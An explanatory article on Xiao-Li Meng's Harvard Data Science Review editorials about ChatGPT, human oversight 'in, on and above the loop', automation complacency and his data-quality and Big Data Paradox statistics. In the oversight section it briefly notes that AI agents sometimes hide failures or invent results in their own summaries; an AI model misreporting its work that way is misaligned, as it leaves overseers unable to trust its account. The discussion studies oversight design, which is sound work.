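# Xiao-Li Meng's Harvard Data Science Review editorials on ChatGPT and AI

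## Xiao-Li Meng, his journal and his first encounters with ChatGPT

Xiao-Li Meng is a statistician at Harvard University and the founding editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Data Science Review* (HDSR). Between April 2023 and spring 2025, he wrote a series of editorials for the journal in response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Their subjects include the role of people around automated systems, the kinds of intelligence involved in a chatbot, and the future of statistics as a profession. Meng also tried out many of his ideas in a light-hearted magazine column, an interview and a comment on another group's article, so the same idea can appear in several versions, some more careful than others.

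Meng took a degree in mathematics at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1982 and a doctorate in statistics at Harvard in 1990. He taught at the University of Chicago for ten years, then returned to Harvard, where he chaired the statistics department from 2004 to 2012 and was dean of the graduate school of arts and sciences until 2017, according to the profile that opens an interview by Chen (2026) in *Statistician 2.0*. He studies the foundations of statistical inference and the computing methods that statisticians use to carry it out.

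HDSR launched on July 2, 2019, as an open-access journal of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, published by MIT Press, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019). Its founders wanted a cross between a research journal, a teaching publication and a popular magazine. According to MIT News' *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review*, the first issue covered topics ranging from the disputed authorship of Lennon–McCartney songs to the prediction of drug approvals. More than 60 percent of the journal's submissions have come through invitations from its editorial board.

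Meng's editorial for that first issue was titled "Data Science: An Artificial Ecosystem", which is also the journal's founding claim. He explained the phrase in a public conversation in December 2019 that The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, wrote up. Data science is "artificial" because people made it and it runs on computers, and an "ecosystem" because the fields inside it change one another. Statisticians had spent a century lending their methods to agriculture, genetics and economics, and had felt good about it. Now the exchange with other fields was changing statistics itself, and Meng warned that a field dies out if it does not evolve with its surroundings.

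The claim rules out treating data science as one more discipline. In Stats + Stories' *Introducing The Harvard Data Science Review*, Meng told the podcast's hosts that he found it hard to name any field to which data science is irrelevant. In the 2019 conversation he argued that universities should not found a department of data science, since they rarely have a "Department of Science", and he praised the University of California, Berkeley, for setting up a university-wide division instead. No measurement could refute the metaphor, but it implies that nobody owns data science, so lawyers, philosophers and librarians have a say in it alongside the people who write the code. HDSR's board includes legal scholars and philosophers for that reason. More than three years before ChatGPT, Meng also told the podcast's hosts that an ecosystem can suffer disasters, and he mentioned AI in the same remark.

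### The editorials on AI

Meng was on sabbatical from mid-2021 to the end of 2022, so he returned as editor just as ChatGPT was spreading. In the first of these editorials, *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop*, published in April 2023, Meng (2023) wrote that people could be in the loop of an automated system, behind it or above it. *AI (Agnostic and Independent) Data Science: Is It Possible?* (2023) followed in July. The last editorial of the year, in volume 5, issue 4, was *Human Intelligence, Artificial Intelligence, and Homo sapiens Intelligence?* In October, HDSR also published a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker on the same theme, *The Intelligence and Rationality of AI and Humans* (2023).

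*Future Shock* (Leslie and Meng, 2024), published in May 2024, shares its title with a special issue of the journal on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. The title comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about societies that cannot keep up with the pace of change. David Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary University of London, which hosted the launch of the issue's policy forum. In August 2024, *From COVID-19 to GPT-4o* (Meng, 2024) marked the journal's first five years. Meng's spring 2025 editorial was about his own field, statistics. In *If Statistics Must Die, Let It Go Out With All Its Styles*, Meng (2025) summarized its argument for fellow statisticians, writing that statistics will survive as a subject but might not survive as a profession.

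That summary appeared in "XL-Files", the column Meng writes for the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. He also first described using ChatGPT in "XL-Files".

### A plan, eight maxims and a pun

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that repeatedly estimates what comes next in a text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text. After the words "To develop a successful fundraising", the token "strategy" would get a high probability and "abacus" almost none.

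The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and checks, at each position, the probability *p* that the model gave to the token the human writer used. The penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Developers afterwards train the model further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Meng, talking to Chen in early 2025, called much of this "brute force", meaning huge datasets, huge numbers of parameters, and a great deal of computing power and human labor.

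Meng first tried ChatGPT himself on February 25, 2023. He needed a fundraising plan for HDSR and typed a one-line request for one. ChatGPT immediately returned eight steps, which Meng printed in full in his column. It suggested finding donors interested in data science, writing a case for support, setting giving levels with corresponding benefits, holding events, using social media, applying for grants, seeking corporate sponsors, and encouraging supporters to include the journal in their wills.

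Meng found nothing new in the list and no "million-dollar ideas", but the speed impressed him. He knew of no human strategist who could have produced such a list in an instant, and a human employee would have found his instruction too curt to work from. He concluded that the technology will replace some human jobs and do them much better, as the calculator did with the abacus, and that the only open question is how many jobs it will replace.

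The trial supports the point about speed but is weak evidence for the point about jobs. Nearly all eight steps would apply equally well to a museum, so the list leaves out the work a fundraiser is paid to do, which is deciding whom to ask, for how much and in what order. Meng reports no follow-up request that might have shown whether ChatGPT could do that work.

The second trial was easier to judge, because Meng knew the material and had already shown it to human readers. He and several colleagues were writing an article of statistical advice for an astrophysics journal. They had settled on eight maxims, one each for data collection, processing, modeling, assumptions, methods, checking, computation and interpretation. All eight were variations on the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. The one on computation, for example, was "All computations are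 vulnerable to error, but some are more resilient." Meng suspected that the list was too clever. He removed the authors' names and gave the draft to the doctoral students in his course on communicating statistics to review as if for a journal. Their four reports together recommended rejection and resubmission, largely because a list of eight such maxims loses the brevity that made Box's remark worth imitating.

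Meng then asked ChatGPT to condense the eight maxims into four or five. It immediately gave four, under the headings data, modeling, methods and results. He called the list "not perfect" because it omitted the maxim on computation, which he considers critical but often overlooked.

Comparing the two lists suggests that Meng was a little generous. Data collection and processing merge well enough into one line about data, as do modeling and assumptions into one about models. But the maxim on checking is also missing. The original maxim was that some assumptions are easier to check than others, while ChatGPT's version is only that some are more "justifiable and credible", and an assumption can sound credible yet be impossible to check. ChatGPT's short poem about the maxims, which Meng printed in a later column, has lines for data, models, assumptions, methods and interpretations, but also omits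 checking and computation. ChatGPT condensed the list quickly and fluently, but lost the two maxims about catching mistakes. With one list and one chatbot, this may be chance. One would also expect it from a program that has learned what usually matters from people's writing, if people usually overlook the topic.

A third episode came about by accident, when Meng asked ChatGPT to check the English of a sentence describing one of its poems as coming from "an artificial heart". It corrected a verb and added, unprompted, that the phrase was a "unique and interesting touch" because it hinted at heartfelt feeling despite the machine author. Meng asked who could tell that from human intelligence. He immediately hedged, saying that ChatGPT had understood his pun "for all practical purposes", and turned to what he thought more important, that a machine had pleased him. That observation is better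 supported than the one about understanding, because he was best placed to report his own pleasure, while an apt comment on a pun doesn't show that the program understood it.

In the column's most serious passage, which does not follow from any of the three trials, Meng wrote that almost everyone is "in the deep dark" about the science behind ChatGPT and similar products. Without that information, he wrote, nobody can be sure that an engineering "masterstroke" will not bring on a "massive stroke" in society. He thought such a disaster unlikely, but just as people exercise to lower their risk of a stroke, he advised them to start thinking hard about the technology together now and to keep doing so. The trials show why the lack of information mattered to him. He could see that the computation maxim was missing, but he had no way to find out why or to predict what would be missing next time.

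Two years later he sounded calmer. He told Chen that people use black boxes every day and drive cars without knowing how the engine works, because they know enough not to do anything reckless. He still worried about the scale and speed at which AI systems operate.

### The wisdom of a gigantic crowd

By August 2023 Meng had spent part of a summer in a reading group on generative AI that his Harvard colleague Lucas Janson had started. In his follow-up column, Meng wrote that a future version of GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, might be a superlative "wisdom of the crowd". He was discussing a study in which GPT-4 sorted news headlines into positive, negative and neutral to predict the next day's stock market. He argued that if collective feeling moves the market, it makes more sense to trust a program trained on the writing of many people than to trust any one person's reading of the headlines.

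He added that this distinguishes two sides of human intelligence, humanity's collective wisdom and an individual's intellect, and does not put AI above human intelligence. ChatGPT gives individuals access to a digitized form of that collective wisdom, "however incomplete or biased". He also liked its speed. Thirty human experts seldom agree quickly, if at all, whereas ChatGPT produces a synthesis in seconds, though perhaps without the depth that differing human perspectives would bring.

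The title of the year-end editorial names three kinds of intelligence: human, artificial and *Homo sapiens*. The distinction in the August column suggests a natural reading, in which human intelligence would be what a single person has, artificial intelligence what the machine does, and *Homo sapiens* intelligence what the species has accumulated and written down. Meng's later usage fits this reading. *Systems Thinking, Data Minding, and Mindware Agents for Multi-agent Data Analysis Systems* is his comment on LAMBDA, a system of AI programs that helps people analyze data. In it, he says language models can "leverage" *Homo sapiens* intelligence and calls ChatGPT the "wisdom of a gigantic crowd", citing his 2023 work for both phrases.

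How good is the picture? The phrase "wisdom of crowds" has a fairly definite meaning. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024) characterizes it as the aggregation of independent judgments from people who hardly interact, and separates it from collective intelligence, where people coordinate and adapt to one another. Independence is what makes the aggregation work. Suppose that *n* people estimate some quantity, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

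σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and averaging over ten thousand people reduces the typical error to a hundredth of one person's. If ρ is only 0.1, the variance of the average never falls below a tenth of σ², however many people are included, so ten thousand people do about as well as ten independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everybody shares.

The texts used to train a language model are far from independent. Journalists rewrite wire stories, students paraphrase encyclopedias, and websites copy one another. A thousand pages that trace back to one mistaken article can look like a thousand separate sources. Meng noticed a version of this problem when he caught ChatGPT inventing references to his own work. He warned that such fabrications could be used to train later models and, like a lie told often enough, come to look true. Writers are also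 becoming less independent of one another as more of them use a model's help. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* argues more generally that these programs are changing how people gather, access and share information online.

A second mismatch is that a crowd's estimate is an average, while a language model does not average its sources. If they give five different dates for an event, the model will normally produce one of the five or another plausible date rather than the midpoint. Its further training on people's ratings also gives some members of the crowd far more weight than others.

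The crowd picture holds up better on the tasks Meng uses it for. For the LAMBDA comment, he asked ChatGPT what a person should consider before a do-it-yourself home project, and got a sensible list that ran from cost and time to building permits and household relationships. Such a list should cover many considerations, and a large crowd will think of more of them than one person would, even when its members copy each other. The stock market example works for a different reason, because the goal there is to measure the crowd's feeling. Neither reason applies to a factual question on which most of the written record is wrong. Consistent with this limit, Meng says in the comment that for brainstorming and strategy, it would be as silly not to consult ChatGPT as to trust everything it produces.

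Since 2023 the picture has also come to leave out some of what the models can do. Developers no longer train them only on what people have written. They also give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to favor the attempts that succeed. A model trained this way can come to rely on steps that are rare in the written record, if they work. By 2026 AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. The writing of Meng's crowd still supplied the definitions, the notation and many of the techniques. But nobody in the crowd had written down those proofs, and pooling its writing does not explain how a model found them.

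## People in the loop, behind the loop and above the loop

The title of Meng's April 2023 editorial places people in, behind and above the loop. "In the loop" was already the common phrase for a person who takes part in an automated system's decisions as the system makes them, and Meng added "behind the loop" and "above the loop". This section is not based on the editorial's text, so it leaves open how Meng defines these positions. His definitions are hard to guess reliably from the title, because other writers use very similar phrases to mean different things.

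### What other writers mean by the loop

The word "loop" may come from control theory, according to the 2021 paper *Let Me Take Over*. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating up or down and measures again. A person can join such a loop in several ways, which engineers usually distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing.

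Suppose a bank uses a program to assess loan applications. If a loan officer must sign each decision before it goes out, the officer is in the loop. If the program sends out decisions and the officer can stop or reverse them, the officer is on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes this distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux and argues that only the officer on the loop is overseeing anything. The officer who must sign every decision is part of the system, and if signing becomes routine, nobody is supervising the program.

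"Out of the loop" has two meanings. In the debate about autonomous weapons, it describes a system that picks its targets and fires without human input. Psychologists who study automation apply it to people who are still on duty but have lost track of what the machine is doing. A pilot who is officially on the loop can therefore be out of the loop in this second sense.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets a system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. The similar wording doesn't show that Meng meant the same thing by "above the loop".

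Some writers define the loop more broadly. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), it includes a system's requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operation and governance. This is a useful reminder that people shape a system long before anyone sees its output, but it makes "there is a human in the loop" nearly useless as a safety claim. If the programmer, the hospital director and the regulator are all in the loop, a patient can't tell from the phrase whether anyone looked at their scan. In *Humanwashing*, a title modeled on "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that indiscriminate talk of loops hides both what people do in a system and what they achieve. Meng's title at least gives separate names to the different places people can occupy, which makes it harder to be vague in this way.

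### Learning from small mistakes

Meng gave his clearest argument for why AI needs unusual care in his 2025 interview with Chen. People manage well with black boxes, he said, because they learn by trial and error. Someone who misuses an appliance loses some money or suffers a minor injury, and doesn't do it again. A powerful AI system can instantly make mistakes on a massive scale, with irreversible consequences, so "we often don't get a second chance." He concluded that people who build such systems should copy the safety rules of chemistry and biology laboratories. These rules seem excessive on most days, but they exist to prevent rare catastrophes, and in time they become part of how everyone works.

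Meng's everyday examples support a narrower claim than the one he starts from, namely that people use black boxes safely when somebody else has examined how they work. Drivers don't understand their engines, but the manufacturer's engineers do, and crash tests, inspections and recalls protect drivers from the engineers' mistakes. In 2023 Meng thought almost nobody could examine ChatGPT in this way. This difference between AI and cars strengthens his conclusion.

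The point about scale and speed is easy to put into numbers. If a system makes errors at a rate *e*, handles *v* cases a day and runs for *t* days before anyone notices a fault, it makes

*e* × *v* × *t*

errors before anyone can learn from them. Take a person and a program that are equally good and err once in 1,000 cases. The person handles 50 cases a day and makes one mistake every 20 days. The program handles a million and makes 1,000 mistakes a day, or 7,000 if the fault takes a week to come to light.

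Meng leaves out an advantage of scale. A fault that occurs 1,000 times a day is much easier to detect than one that occurs every 20 days, so *t* may shrink as *v* grows. But this happens only if someone records each case and the outcome is known quickly. His "often" is also too strong for much of what people do with AI, since a clumsy email is easy to rewrite. It fits better when the harm is permanent or slow to appear, and it fits AI agents, which can delete files, move money or publish private data before anyone has read what they are doing.

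The comparison with laboratories is imperfect, because chemists wrote many of their rules after accidents in their own or other laboratories. For AI to have rules before its worst accidents happen, its developers and users need to learn from small mistakes, through trials and gradual introduction. Meng also proposed building "counter-tools" alongside the black boxes to detect faults, audit and interpret the systems, and guard against harm. He compared this to developing missile defenses together with missiles, and he wanted statisticians to do much of the work.

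The worry about speed also runs through the "Future Shock" project, where it concerns whole societies. Meng and other HDSR editors held a public panel under that title on December 14, 2023, before Leslie and Meng published their editorial in May 2024. The panel's announcement referred to the "hasty industrialization" of generative AI and raised the question of how regulators, civil society and the public could respond both swiftly and effectively. The special issue's policy forum opened in London in June 2024. According to Queen Mary University of London, the panelists there called for international cooperation, spending on AI safety research and regulation that puts the public good first. Leslie said that "dual use", meaning the possibility that people turn generative AI into a weapon, needed immediate attention. Few people would argue against such broad aims. The most practical items at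 the launch were a web platform and a set of workbooks from Leslie's colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, meant to help public bodies use AI responsibly.

### Breast cancer screening as a test case

Breast cancer screening, which is not Meng's example, illustrates what people in different positions around the loop can do. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI software scored each mammogram for risk and helped radiologists read it. Most mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two. In interim results, the AI group's reading workload was 44% lower.

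Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, so a clear fall in cancers between rounds would be better evidence that the software helps to find the dangerous ones.

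The radiologist reading an image is in the loop in the engineers' sense, since no result goes out without a reading. The radiologist can correct the software on that image. But screening finds only a few cancers per thousand women, and a woman whose cancer was missed may turn up at another clinic up to two years later, so a single radiologist is unlikely to find out that the software does badly on, say, one make of scanner.

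Someone who monitors all the clinics is on the loop. If a software update doubles the number of women called back for more tests, this person could notice within days and switch it off. An update that makes the software miss more cancers would not cause a jump in callbacks, and the callback rate might even look better.

The health authority sets the risk score below which one reader is enough. It is also the only one of these parties that can count the missed cancers, because it can link screening records to a cancer registry. But it can count them only after a year or two, which is too late for the women concerned. This is an ordinary example of Meng's problem of scale and speed, since the volume is large and the disease itself keeps *t* long. The problem is also a strong reason to run a randomized trial first, because a trial limits how many women a fault can affect and provides a comparison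 group that reveals the fault.

A further difficulty is that the radiologist in the Swedish trial used the software to get through the images and was also expected to catch its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses diagnostic radiology as a scenario, treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may hold at the same time. It describes oversight as a cycle in which people monitor a system, compare the risks with their goals, decide, and intervene if necessary.

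### Does the person in the loop help?

In the Swedish trial, radiologists with software did better than pairs of radiologists without it. Because both groups had radiologists, the trial can't show whether the radiologist added anything to the software. People who cite evidence for keeping a human in the loop often confuse these two questions.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. This loss came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a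 text. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* cites one of the decision tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, which AI did better without a person involved.

The experiments are from 2023 or earlier, so they tested older AI. However, newer models don't obviously strengthen the case for keeping a human in the loop. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that combining people with AI led to gains when the people were better than the AI to begin with and to losses when the AI was better, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

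A little algebra shows why. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A person reviews each answer, overrides wrong answers with probability *r* and right ones with probability *f*. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

This is higher than *a* only if *r*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). When the program is right half the time, the reviewer only has to be more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one. At 90%, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore goes from raising accuracy to lowering it as the program improves.

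Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) points out that the usual case for a human in the loop assumes that people decide better than AI, which isn't always true. Suppose a diagnostic program is right 80% of the time. By the formula above, a doctor reviewing its diagnoses to improve on its accuracy would have to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one, and would then still have to find the correct one. Some doctors may manage that, but comparing the program with doctors working alone wouldn't show whether they can, because reviewing a diagnosis is a different task from making one.

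The algebra treats *r* as fixed, but there are good reasons to think it falls with use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and more so if they see it before forming their own view. Users of AI agents, who have to approve one step after another, often stop reading what they approve.

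The studies they cite vary in strength. In one from 2026, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time but fail in just the cases where a reviewer is needed. Another study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is close to the screening example. Before doctors at four Polish centers began using AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop, but loss of practice is a plausible cause. The evidence from brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot is much more preliminary, and several of the reports about bored programmers are first-person accounts.

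Mitchell and her coauthors also make a believable prediction about how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor smooth, confident summaries, which are harder to review critically.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) identifies a more basic conflict in policing, which better training for reviewers would not remove. An officer using a narrow tool only has to judge whether its output makes sense in a familiar context, but a general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself. If it summarizes a case file, the officer can check the summary properly only by reading the file, and then the model has saved no time. A police force therefore cannot count on both the hours saved and the safety of human review.

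### What the other places would need

The failures in the loop strengthen the case for putting people elsewhere, because reviewers can't arrange most of the remedies without someone who has authority over the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's and regularly do some of the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the output to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Other proposals are to rotate reviewers, drop targets that reward speed, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. Breaks, rotation and planted errors also work even when the reviewer's judgment has slipped.

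*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes drawbacks in all three positions: approving every decision is slow and turns into rubber-stamping, people who monitor a system become less vigilant, and reviewing overall performance catches harm to individuals late. It recommends combining them according to what is at stake, with individual approval only for high-value decisions or vulnerable people. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, similarly favors selective human oversight, because constant checking is costly and tiring and reviewers disagree about what is acceptable. But it lists as unsolved most of the decisions needed to design selective oversight: when to call in a person, which cases to put first, who should review them and how to settle disagreements.

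People outside the loop need better information about AI agents than they usually get. A monitor needs a signal that distinguishes harmful actions from merely unusual ones. Later reviewers need a record of what the agent did, which can't be the agent's own summary because agents sometimes hide failures or invent results. People outside the loop also need the power to act on what they find. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, lists the right to override an output among the main forms of oversight but notes that this right depends on an institution's willingness to bear the cost. For example, a screening authority must have kept enough radiologists to go back to two readers per image if it discovers a fault.

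Lawmakers have mostly focused on the person who supervises the system in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. The Act became law in 2024, and most of its requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

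Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn regulators against carelessly adding a person to a system, assuming that people will supply what the machine lacks. A system that combines the two has its own problems, and the person may be there for different purposes: to correct errors, to explain a decision to whoever it affects, to take responsibility, or just to slow things down. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy might still be worth having for one of the other purposes, but then the law should name that purpose instead of accuracy.

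Article 14 is mainly about catching and stopping errors, and on that point the objection of Mitchell and her coauthors is hard to answer. Rules like this list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can do it at every decision. A regulator could ask for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch in normal work. But Mitchell and her coauthors warn that employers could use such figures to monitor staff, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better.

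## Data quality and the errors of language models

Reviewing a program's output may reveal the program's mistakes, but often not mistakes in the data. Meng was working on this problem well before ChatGPT. In *Enhancing (publications on) data quality*, Meng (2021) proposed that statisticians practice "data minding", a strict inspection of a dataset before anyone analyzes it. Statisticians already asked how data were collected, and Meng wanted them also to ask how the data were conceived, processed, looked after and passed on.

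Meng built on other people's accounts of the life of data. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing described a cycle that runs from generating data to interpreting them. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli stressed that someone must first decide what to treat as data, and the information scholar Christine Borgman wrote about the "after lives" of data, when others reuse them. Meng placed data minding just before the analysis, to review everything that has happened so far.

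Later users can benefit from the inspection only if somebody writes the history down. Meng called such an account a "data confession", and it includes anything that may have harmed the data's quality. Authors have good reasons not to write one, since it may bring criticism, extra work or a weaker conclusion. Meng pointed to medicine, where everyone expects a drug to come with a list of side effects. He worried less about "garbage in, garbage out" than about "garbage in, package out", because people throw away garbage they recognize but may buy it in a nice package.

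He also wrote a confession about his own estimates of how many pages eight research articles in a special issue of a statistics journal spent on each phase of the cycle. By his figures, about 42% of the pages dealt with analysis and methods, while six of the eight articles mentioned pre-processing briefly or not at all. He admitted that he had judged the page counts by eye, that the manuscripts had different fonts and margins, and that he had counted one passage under two phases. These defects are unlikely to reverse the finding. His confession does not mention that his table has an entry of 2 pages out of 28 for an article listed with 18 pages in every other column, presumably a typing error he had not noticed.

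### Four questions

In his 2026 comment on the LAMBDA system, Meng turned the inspection into a checklist:

- Why did people collect the data, and who conceived them?
- Who collected the data, and how?
- When and where did they collect them?
- What has anyone done to the data since?

The articles Meng had read in 2021 show why each question matters. Bolin and colleagues counted pedestrians in Amsterdam, London and Stockholm by tracing the Wi-Fi signals of mobile phones, but the number of phones can differ from the number of pedestrians. Meng carries two phones, and on family trips he leaves at least one in the hotel. The number of phones per person may therefore differ between a business district and a tourist area, and a single correction factor could be wrong for both.

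The second question matters for a study of terrorism by Tickle and colleagues, who looked for changes over time in a database that starts in 1970. Until 1997 the database included events that "came to the attention" of its compilers. From January 1998 they required later confirmation and a minimum number of criteria. One of the few changes the statistical method detected fell in that month, so it may reflect the new rules rather than a change in terrorism.

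For the fourth question, Wright and colleagues used Danish registers to predict older people's need for health care. To give everyone an equally long history, they left out people who had moved into or out of Denmark during the period. Meng wondered whether some of those who came back had done so partly for the health care. If so, leaving them out would understate the need.

His best-known example of the third question involves a study by Masselot and colleagues, who were looking for the temperature at which Montreal should warn older residents about a heat wave. They compared the weather with the "daily count" of deaths from all causes, and Meng could not tell whether this counted deaths that occurred on a given day or deaths the city learned of that day.

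An invented example shows how much delays in recording deaths can matter. Suppose a city normally has 40 deaths a day, and a five-day heat wave causes 20 more each day. Each death is equally likely to be recorded on the day it occurs or on any of the next nine days. Then only 30 of the 100 extra deaths appear in the counts for the hot days, and the other 70 appear later. If a warning system halves the extra deaths, it saves 50 lives, but the counts for the hot days fall by only 15. Chance alone moves a five-day total of this size by about 15, so an analyst might well conclude that the warnings did little. If deaths were counted by the day they occurred, the total would fall by 50, about three times what chance would usually produce.

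Meng's two accounts of this example differ. In 2021 he wrote that the description was unclear and that it should be simple to check whether Montreal corrected its counts for late reports. In the 2026 comment he describes a study of warning systems' effects whose authors "never questioned" the counts, and he treats the ambiguity as something they could easily have avoided. He doesn't show in either text that the counts were wrong, and the hidden lives are his illustration of what might happen, not a result of the Montreal study. The example still supports his point about documentation, because a reader had no way to find out whether the counts were wrong.

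### Why size does not make up for quality

Meng's distrust of large datasets has a mathematical basis. Take a population in which each person has some value *G*, such as 1 for a Trump voter and 0 for anyone else. Let *R* be 1 if the person's value gets into the dataset and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f* be the share of the population in the dataset. The average in the dataset then differs from the true average by the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, therefore wrote the error as

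*ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *G* and *ρ* is the "data defect correlation", the correlation between a person's value and whether the dataset includes it. The formula is exact, as long as people answer truthfully. It concerns the error of an average, and Meng noted that nobody had yet worked out a general equivalent for other quantities, such as the largest value in a population.

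To put the error in familiar terms, Meng calculated the size of a simple random sample that would do equally well on average. A random sample of *n* people from a large population has a mean squared error of about *σ*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives an effective sample size of about

*f* / ((1 − *f*) *ρ*²).

With *f* at 1% and *ρ* at 0.005, this comes to 404. The formula does not include the population size, so the answer is the same whether the 1% is two thousand people or two million. Roughly 232 million Americans could vote in 2016, and 1% of them is about 2.3 million people. An analyst who treated those 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, when the right figure is about 5. Meng described this as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" and called it the Big Data Paradox.

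Random selection typically keeps the correlation *ρ* near 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. For American voters that is about 0.00007, so even a correlation of 0.005 is large by comparison. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps *ρ* as small as random selection does.

Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compared administrative records covering 80% of the population with a survey of 1% of the population that had a 60% response rate. The records give the better average unless their *ρ* is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage the factor falls to about 13, and he was no longer confident in the records.

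### Elections and vaccines

Nobody can estimate *ρ* from the dataset alone, because *R* is 1 for everyone in it. Election results later show the true vote shares, so Meng compared the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, one of the largest American election surveys, with the actual results in each state. For Clinton's supporters *ρ* was centered near zero, and for Trump's it was close to −0.005, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. If *ρ* stays the same from state to state, the error relative to that of a random sample should grow with the square root of the number of voters, which gives a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The slope for Trump was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09. For Clinton it was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with zero. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's actual share only in Washington,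 D.C., Hawaii and Vermont, which all have few voters.

The figure of 400 is less reliable than this pattern. To get it, Meng imagined pooling all the late polls of 2016, which he guessed very roughly might hold the opinions of up to 1% of eligible voters, and applied the *ρ* from a much smaller survey. But *ρ* can change with *f*. Suppose that half the voters support Trump and that these supporters are 10% less likely than the others to answer. They will make up about 47.4% of the answers whether 0.1% or 1% of the population responds. Since the error stays the same while *f* rises tenfold, *ρ* must rise about threefold. The effective sample size stays near 360 however many people answer. This supports Meng's distrust of size, but it also means that applying the *ρ* from one dataset to another is risky.

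Vaccination was another rare case in which survey estimates could be checked, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the people who had received a first dose. In a 2021 paper, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three surveys with this count. The largest survey, which recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14 points. Estimates from an Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people were off by about 4 points, and their 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

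The Facebook survey, the largest, estimated overall vaccination about as accurately as a random sample of nine people would have. A random sample of *n* people typically misses a share near one half by about 0.5/√*n*, so an error of 17 points is typical of a sample of about nine. Bradley and colleagues put the survey's effective sample size at less than 10 in April. Its organizers published overall estimates of vaccination even though they had said that the survey's purpose was to compare places, periods and groups, and that readers should treat its overall estimates with caution. Meng's first question is meant to bring out this kind of answer.

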